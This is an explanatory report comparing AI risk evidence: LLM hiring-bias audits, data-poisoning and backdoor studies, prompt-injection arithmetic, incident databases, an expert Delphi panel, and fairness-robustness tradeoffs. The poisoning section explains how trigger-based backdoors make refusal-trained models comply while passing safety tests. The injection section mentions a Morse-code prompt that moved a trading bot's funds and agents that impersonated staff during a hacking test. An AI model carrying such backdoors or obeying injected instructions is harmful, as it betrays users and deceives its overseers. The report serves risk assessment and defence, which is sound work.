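Economists test whether an employer discriminates by sending out pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method to test 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to call the candidate, at a setting meant to produce the same answer every time.

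The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 towards White names | 1.92 towards men |
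| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 towards women |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3.01 towards Black names | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The evidence that language models prefer White men dates from 2023, and the preference has since reversed. Gao and colleagues don't regard this as an improvement, because an applicant who loses an interview over a name has the same complaint whichever group the model favors.

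If a screening tool had GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of about two percentage points, a million applications from people with Black names would lead to about 21,000 fewer calls than a million identical applications from people with White names. A given gap is also proportionally larger when employers call few applicants. In an American experiment from 2004, employers called so few people that a gap of 3.2 points meant 50 percent more calls for White names.

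Hiring decisions also vary less between employers when they use the same software. An applicant whom a prejudiced manager turns down can try another company, but an applicant whom a model puts at a disadvantage faces the same disadvantage at every company that uses it. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

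The average gap also conceals some unfairness. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. The White name won in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, and the 2.12-point gap reflects only the difference between those numbers. Even the most consistent of the newer models changed its answer in 547 pairs when only the name changed. An auditor who checks only whether the average gap is zero would miss the cases that cancel out.

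The simplest control is to remove names before the model sees an application. That would eliminate the gap in this experiment, where only the names differed, but real applications also contain schools, addresses, clubs and career breaks. Developers can evidently also change the gap. Over three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to showing no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think changes in later training are the likely reason, although comparing finished models can't prove it. They also tested mostly smaller models, some with hidden reasoning switched off, so an employer would need to repeat the test on its own system.

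### Data poisoning

Until recently, many researchers assumed that larger models were harder to poison. They thought an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, and the largest models learn from so much text that nobody could plausibly supply that share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase, the trigger, appeared. A behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears is called a backdoor.

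The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent would have had to supply about 600 times as much poisoned text.

Gibberish does little harm, but Souly and colleagues also tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model still refused without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the poisoning.

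Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. This suggests one control, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also strengthen a backdoor when it is mixed with the poisoned data during training.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced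 German at most 4 percent of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so those lists don't show which of them goes with German. By default the model associates German mostly with the task, so the trigger has no effect when someone asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without any German, so adding them shifts the association to the trigger.

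A second experiment, in which nobody attacked the model, is more worrying because it involved a technique that developers use for safety. They sometimes train a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, hoping that it won't cheat without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues found that training on these examples alone left misaligned answers at about 7 percent, roughly the rate without this training. When the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16 percent under the instruction to cheat but did not change under a normal instruction.

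These were small models, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data of a similar kind. Even so, a company that tests each supplier's data separately could approve a batch that is harmful only in combination with another. Testing the finished model is better, but the tester would have to guess the trigger.

Neither group measured how often anyone does this to a commercial product, since both attacked only models they had trained themselves. Their results also show why a count of known attacks would be hard to interpret. A successful backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so a short list of incidents could mean that few people have tried or that few have been caught.

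### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it processes in the same form. An assistant that summarises email gets the company's rules, the user's request and the text of the message as one long sequence. Developers train models to obey the rules and the request and to treat the message as information, but this training can fail because it does not strictly separate instructions from information.

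The harm from an injection, like that from other flaws in AI agents, depends on what the assistant can do. Controls outside the model, such as asking the user to approve each outgoing message, limit the damage even when the injection succeeds. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, covers ways of both preventing attacks and managing their consequences.

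A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts. If an assistant obeys one hidden instruction in 200, the risk from a single malicious email is low. But an attacker who can send 1,000 such emails has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Even with a defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker still has a 39 percent chance.

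| Chance that one attempt works | After 1 attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 39% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If one kind of trick never works on a model, repeating it a thousand times achieves nothing. An attacker can also learn from each failure, as the British testers did when thousands of automated prompts finally got a chatbot to describe how to make anthrax. And once a text has worked on one copy of an assistant, it will probably work on others, so attacking a second victim takes much less effort than attacking the first.

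Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that AI models' usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. The interview's example was a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

### Why past frequency misleads when there is an attacker

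A hallucination doesn't move somewhere else when a developer fixes it, but an attack can.

Suppose a company's assistant reads emails and invoices. A hidden instruction works 2 percent of the time in an email and 1 percent of the time in an invoice, and both take the same effort to send. Attackers therefore choose email, making 1,000 attempts in a year and succeeding 20 times. The company has no record of any attack through an invoice, so it spends its whole security budget on email and cuts the success rate there to 0.2 percent.

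On last year's figures, the company should expect two successful attacks. But attackers now do better with invoices, where 10 of their 1,000 attempts succeed. The company thought it had cut its losses by 90 percent, but it has only halved them. If the same money could have brought the success rate on both routes down to 0.5 percent, the attackers would have succeeded only five times, whichever route they chose, but the company's incident log would have given it no reason to spend anything on invoices.

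A defence can also work better than the past frequency of attacks suggests, because attackers may respond to it. If each attempt costs £5 and each success brings in £1,000, attacks are profitable only when more than 0.5 percent of them succeed. Cutting the success rate of both routes to 0.4 percent would therefore make the attacks unprofitable. Someone working from last year's 1,000 attempts would predict four successes, but attackers who want money would stop or target another company. A government trying to steal a particular document might continue regardless of cost.

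For the same reason, a failure that has never happened may still be likely. Attackers may have had an easier route, or may not have known that the attack was practical. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning a large model takes less effort than people had thought, and records of earlier attacks can't reflect that.

The likelihood of an attack is easier to estimate in two parts. The first is the chance that an attacker with a given budget, skill and access will succeed by the best available route, which testers can measure if they are free to change tactics. The second is how many such attackers there are and what they want. This part depends mostly on threat intelligence and judgement, and a company may have to revise it as soon as it announces a new defence.

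## Do incident records and expert panels agree on what comes first?

They mostly disagree. Records of AI incidents contain many scams and faked videos but very few cyberattacks. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts placed weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe AI risks, but not scams. Incident records count harms that somebody noticed and reported, whereas the experts estimated how bad things could get by 2030.

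### How the databases collect incidents

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors review the submissions and give each new incident a number. The numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Incident 1,828 happened during a safety test, when AI agents operated by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff.

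The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. It listed about 19,565 in early December, more than ten times as many. The OECD also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, and interprets harm broadly. One recent entry is a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product database to train ChatGPT. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a rising count may partly reflect more articles about AI.

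*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced MIT's AI Incident Tracker as a proof of concept in which a language model sorts the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It uses the same 24 categories of risk as the expert survey, which makes the two easier to compare. But it collects no incidents of its own, so it inherits every gap in the database and can't serve as an independent check.

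### What the records contain

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
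| Faked sexual images and sexual abuse material | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Civil rights and automated decisions by institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns that these numbers don't measure how often each harm occurs, and the political group is a good example. After seeing reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, and without them the group would drop from second place to joint sixth.

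The group for legal and official documents has the opposite problem. It contains only 19 incidents, whereas Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material is larger than the whole AI Incident Database. If the editors imported Charlotin's whole list, hallucination would become the most common AI failure on record, even though the number of court decisions would be the same.

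A count also gives every incident the same weight. In one entry from this period, a college's AI system reportedly skipped some graduates' names at a ceremony. In another, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people during the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

MIT's tracker rates each incident's severity on ten kinds of harm, from deaths to lost privacy, to try to correct for this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the reviewers' final, agreed ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. With agreement between reviewers this low,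 any ranking of incidents by severity depends heavily on which person or model rated them.

The *AI Incident Tracker* also sorts incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. About 3 percent involve uses that the law would prohibit as "unacceptable", and 35 percent involve "high-risk" uses. These figures reflect what people used the systems for more than the damage that resulted. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the law whether it wrongly rejects one person or ten thousand. Four of the eight models in the pilot agreed with the reviewers on these levels less than chance would predict, though the model that the tracker was using at the time was not one of them. New instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the reviewers' standard, but the researchers developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents.

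### What the records leave out

About half of the incidents in the tracker involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Their share is large because they are easy to see and report. A journalist can embed a faked video of a prime minister selling cryptocurrency in an article, whereas a job applicant turned down by a biased model gets the same rejection email as anyone else and sees no sign of the bias. Employment cases therefore tend to reach the tracker through lawsuits, such as the one alleging that the hiring company Eightfold secretly scored applicants.

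Attacks on AI systems are also easy to miss, and a company that finds one has reasons to keep quiet. The EU and California now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. According to slides NIST has published, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

This probably partly explains why very few of the incidents from the last three years that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes to malicious actors are cyberattacks. Most are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. The victim of a voice-cloning scam usually learns that the voice was fake, but a ransomware victim can't tell from the encrypted files whether the criminals used a language model to write the code.

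Trends in the records need the same care. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year, and the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. A falling share doesn't mean AI systems failed less often. If robustness failures rose from 50 to 80 a year while all incidents rose from 100 to 300, their share would fall from 50 to 27 percent. The totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). In May 2026, for example, the database gained a case from 2021 in which police in Maryland allegedly relied on facial recognition to arrest the wrong woman.

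The most important gap in incident records is that they leave out harms that haven't happened yet. An AI-assisted pandemic would have no entries today, whether or not one is possible.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

An expert panel can consider such cases. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues ran one between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes them. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

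For each of the 24 risks, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm. Three of them were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias |
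| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths or injuries | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

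The experts did this twice. Under "business as usual", companies and governments would carry on as before and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, in order:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
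|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities that could cause mass harm, whoever or whatever uses them. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack others, so the two categories overlap. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and countries to release unsafe systems in order to stay ahead. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

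Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Besides the top five, they included environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals (both about 17 percent), governance failure (14 percent), and inequality and unemployment. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 percent. Power centralisation was at 11 percent, as was inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

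Hallucination belongs under "false information", which ranked fifth and covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread without anyone intending it; deliberate disinformation is a separate category. Discrimination, unequal performance between groups, lack of robustness, and security vulnerabilities (including data poisoning and prompt injection) all ranked outside the top five, and none was among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

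### How much the order means

The order of the risks ranked third to fifth means very little. Average severity was 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, 3.47 for power centralisation and 3.44 for false information, so only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate third place from fifth. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe are also wide, at 15 to 28 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 9 to 18 percent for false information.

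An average on this scale can also hide the chance of catastrophe. One expert on discrimination put 70 percent on substantial harm and 30 percent on severe harm. That gives an average of 3.3, not far below the 3.44 for false information, even though this expert put nothing on catastrophe. This happens because the scale treats very unequal increases in harm as equal. Going from a $10 million loss to a $1 billion loss adds one point, and so does going from $1 billion to $100 billion, an increase a hundred times as large. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead would put environmental harm and AI systems with their own goals ahead of false information.

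The researchers also showed all 272 experts the full list and asked which three risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so experts picked even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that people may give more weight to risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

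Discrimination is probably one of those harms. The researchers' scale rates "institutionalised discrimination" as only substantial, the same level as a single death or a $1 million loss. It becomes severe when it amounts to systemic oppression. A hiring model that put millions of Black applicants at a disadvantage would outrank a $50 million fraud only if it contributed to something close to apartheid. Discrimination therefore ranks low partly because of how the researchers wrote the scale. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and a panel can't compare discrimination with deaths without some conversion of this kind. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* argues that such a high threshold for catastrophe pushes experts to look past bias and hallucination.

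The catastrophe threshold is high for deaths, but the financial threshold is lower than it sounds. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap between levels, so a $50 billion loss fits none of them. If an expert adds up five years of damage, $20 billion a year is enough for a catastrophe. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below that figure, even with mitigations. A 12 percent chance of "catastrophe" can therefore include ordinary losses that add up over several years as well as an engineered pandemic.

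Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. A formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function may keep them off the transplant list until they die. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, those patients might be no better off without the formula. An expert who counts all the harm from a flawed system will give a higher answer than one who counts only the harm it adds compared with the alternative.

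The researchers warn against combining the percentages as if the catastrophes were independent, because they are probably linked. With 18 catastrophes at 10 percent each, that calculation would give an 85 percent chance of at least one by 2030. But a single disaster could fall under three headings, for example if racing between companies led to a release that let criminals build a weapon.

The panel may be more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves through a public form, and only 20 percent of the 826 people the researchers invited from their own database or colleagues' nominations completed the survey. Almost four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine members worked for frontier AI companies. Members also rated risks in their own specialities, and people who specialise in a risk usually think it matters. Forecasting tournaments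 have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. I would read the panel's percentages as a rough measure of concern. They are good enough to distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 6 percent one, but too uncertain to use in calculating expected losses for a budget.

### Who is exposed and who can act

The panel agreed more about who is exposed to these risks. For almost every risk, it rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 out of 5. People in the second group may never use AI themselves, such as a bank customer who loses a loan because of a model that only the bank uses. The panel rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

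The ratings for responsibility were almost the reverse. Developers of general-purpose models got median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, while affected people got 2 or 3. The researchers point out that aviation and medicine have a similar gap, but that enforced standards and liability give manufacturers in those industries a reason to protect the public. An AI developer that delays a release to make it safer bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

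Some panel members disagreed. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if knife makers were held responsible for every stabbing, they would sell only blunt knives. Another thought cloud companies should bear more responsibility for discrimination, because many small developers turn on the platform's bias detection and trust it to work.

The ratings can't settle this argument because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of having a duty to act, being able to act and having contributed to the harm. A government may have the duty and power to stop AI-run fraud without having caused any of it, and a rating of 5 doesn't show which of the three the expert had in mind.

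The panel also considered 14 sectors and found information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. It rated health care high for discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance. These sector ratings are more useful to a hospital than the overall ranking, in which discrimination and overreliance both come below the top five.

### Where the two rankings differ

| Risk | Incident records | Expert panel |
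|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Largest group in mid-2026 | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Very few cyberattacks | In the top five |
| False information | Common in court filings and official documents | In the top five |
| Power centralisation | Rarely a single event that anyone can report | In the top five |
| Lack of robustness | Most reports of system failures, but a falling share of all incidents | Outside the top five |
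| Discrimination | Common if combined with toxic content, but hard to detect | Outside the top five |

Both rankings can be right about scams. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that a gang used voice-changing software to take about $28 million from more than 20,000 people, one of the larger cases in the AI Incident Database. That loss counts as substantial on the experts' scale, but about 3,500 such gangs would be needed to reach $100 billion. A consumer-protection agency should still put scams near the top of its list, since it already has victims to help and methods to study.

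I trust the expert panel more than the incident count on cyberattacks, because the records omit most attacks and the most serious evidence is recent. The attacks using Claude Code became public in late 2025, around the time the survey ended, and the AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face followed in July 2026.

Both rankings put false information high, but for different reasons. The court cases led to fines, dismissed claims and wasted time. They support the conclusion that hallucination is already causing harm, and that some of this harm is easy to prevent. They don't support the panel's 12.8 percent figure, because none of them involved harm on the scale of a million deaths.

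Incident reports are most useful for their details. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. A developer who reads about this can test for it the same day. An expert's estimate of the risk from "security vulnerabilities" would not have included that detail. Expert panels are more useful for risks with little or no history, such as engineered pandemics or loss of control, and for harms that build up too gradually to make the news.

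Neither method measures how much good a control would do. The closest measure in the Delphi study is the difference between its two scenarios. The experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics, by a little under half for dangerous capabilities and false information, and by less than a third for environmental harm. But the researchers deliberately left it vague what counted as a "pragmatic" mitigation, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a licensing regime. They suggest asking a separate panel which measures would work.

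*Expert Survey* (2025) did include this question, for research projects. Its experts rated each approach from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability (how feasible progress is), and the survey multiplied the two ratings to get a score. Forecasting of AI capabilities came first, and six of the ten highest-scoring approaches aimed to improve tests for dangerous capabilities. These experts also put emerging risks first, but the approaches they rated highest were mostly ways to improve measurement.

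## When does fixing one failure make another worse?

A control can reduce one risk and increase another. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate, and a filter for dangerous requests may also block harmless ones. These side effects matter for ranking because they reduce a control's net benefit. Only a few of them are unavoidable. Some definitions of fairness provably can't all hold at once, whatever method makes the predictions. There is also a proof that robustness conflicts with accuracy, but only for simplified data. The evidence for most other conflicts is experimental, and results can change with the model, the training data and the order in which developers apply their defences.

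### Equally reliable flags, unequal false alarms

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high scores were equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring Black and White defendants went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, because if high scores are equally reliable and the groups reoffend at different rates, the groups' error rates must differ.

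Suppose an insurer runs a fraud detector on 1,000 suspicious claims from each of two groups of customers. Half of the claims in group 1 are fraudulent, compared with a fifth in group 2. In both groups the detector catches 80 percent of the frauds, and 80 percent of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Frauds that the detector flags | 400 | 160 |
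| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| Honest claims that the detector flags | 100 | 40 |
| False alarm rate among honest claims | 20% | 5% |

An investigator would probably call this detector fair, because a flag means the same thing in both groups. But an honest customer in group 1 is four times as likely to face a false accusation. The formula behind this is:

- False alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

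Here p is the share of true cases in the group, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged cases that are true. The formula gives a false alarm rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 percent, for group 2. It follows from the definitions of these rates, so it holds for any detector, including a human one. If PPV and the miss rate are the same in both groups but p is not, the false alarm rates must differ.

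The insurer could bring group 1's false alarms down to 5 percent, but then the share of frauds caught or the share of correct flags would become unequal between the groups. If 80 percent of flags still had to be correct, the detector could catch only 20 percent of the frauds in group 1. If it still caught 80 percent of them, 94 percent of its flags in group 1 would be correct, compared with 80 percent in group 2, giving investigators a reason to be more suspicious of flagged customers in group 1.

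In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. That difference alone would, by the formula, make false alarms about 1.6 times as common for Black defendants. COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap. But "reoffending" in data like these usually means a new arrest. If police are quicker to arrest Black people, part of the 12-point difference comes from policing, and the formula can't separate that part from the rest.

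Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent are true cases, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in both groups.
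- Balance for the negative class: everyone else also has the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the two groups have the same share of true cases. Allowing small violations doesn't help much, because the data must still come close to one of those two exceptions.

The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up, and the choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. When a flag brings a penalty, Chouldechova measures the unfairness as the size of the penalty multiplied by the difference in flag rates. If a flag delays an insurance payment by 60 days, honest customers wait an average of 12 extra days in group 1 and 3 in group 2. Some American probation officers instead use risk scores to decide who needs more support. A false alarm probably does less harm in that case, and overlooking someone who needed the support may matter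 more.

### Robustness against accuracy

In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it, so that it learns to answer correctly even when someone tampers with the input. This usually makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss is unavoidable for one kind of artificial data. Each example has one strong clue that indicates the correct category 95 percent of the time, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is barely better than a coin toss, but averaging them gives the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly barely affects the strong one but can make all the weak ones point to the wrong category.

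A classifier therefore cannot maximize both its accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy under attack. If its error rate on ordinary data is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19 × δ, so a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary data is at most 19 percent accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong clue is 95 percent accurate in both cases, which makes it more robust but about four points less accurate on ordinary data. In this setting, more training data would not remove the conflict.

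The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy may be milder on real data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, and the loss appeared only as they added data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists, in which case the training method causes the loss. They proved that robust self-training, a method that uses extra unlabeled data, avoids the loss in a simple regression problem. It also improved both ordinary and robust accuracy in tests on images.

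Adversarial training can also spread its costs unevenly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, tested it on a standard collection of small images with the same number of examples in every class. These were the results for two of the classes:

| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, normal training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
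| Images under attack, normal training | 100% | 100% |
| Images under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Cats lost far more accuracy than cars and gained much less protection. Xu and colleagues think this happens because cats were already harder to classify. They proved that, in a simple two-class model, adversarial training raises the error rate for the class whose examples vary more and lowers it for the other.

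Xu and colleagues proposed a training method that limits how far any class's error rate can exceed the average. Fixes of this kind can reduce overall accuracy or robustness, as giving more weight to the weaker classes did in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020).

*GF-Score* (2026), a later method for measuring these gaps, cites differences of more than 30 points between classes and lists attempts to close them from nearly every year since 2021. These experiments all involved classifying things such as cats and cars. A face-recognition system could in principle become harder to fool overall while staying easy to fool about one ethnic group, but the experiments did not test that.

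### Privacy against accuracy for small groups

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a model about a single person in its training data. Adding or removing that person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, with a small allowance for exceptions. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, which is strong protection, but nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. Developers meet the limit by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

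The noise matters most for small groups. Suppose a hospital counts how many patients respond to a drug and adds noise that typically shifts the count by 10. This changes the estimated response rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 patients, but by 10 points in a group of 100, which could easily hide the drug's benefit.

Training a model is more complicated than counting, but the effect is similar. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they were not designed for, reports that differential privacy widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that the gap grows as ε gets smaller. People with unusual records also tend to get weaker privacy protection, so they can be worse off on both accuracy and privacy. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness.

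### How defences interact

The survey also covers many other pairs of defences and risks, mostly for models that sort inputs into categories:

| Defence | Intended benefit | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resists manipulated inputs | Wider accuracy gaps; easier to tell whose data the model learned from |
| Outlier removal | Removes poisoned data | May discard records from minorities as outliers |
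| Differential privacy | Protects individual records | Wider accuracy gaps; often easier to fool |
| Fairness training | Evens out results between groups | Easier to fool or poison; usually harder to infer someone's race or sex |

Duddu and colleagues trace many of these effects to overfitting and memorisation. For instance, making a model more accurate for a small group may lead it to memorise some members' records, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out who was in the training data. The researchers used this reasoning to predict the results for two pairs that nobody had studied, then tested both predictions in experiments. More than a dozen pairs had no published evidence. *Amulet* (2025) introduces a software library for such tests and notes that the underlying factors still lack a comprehensive evaluation.

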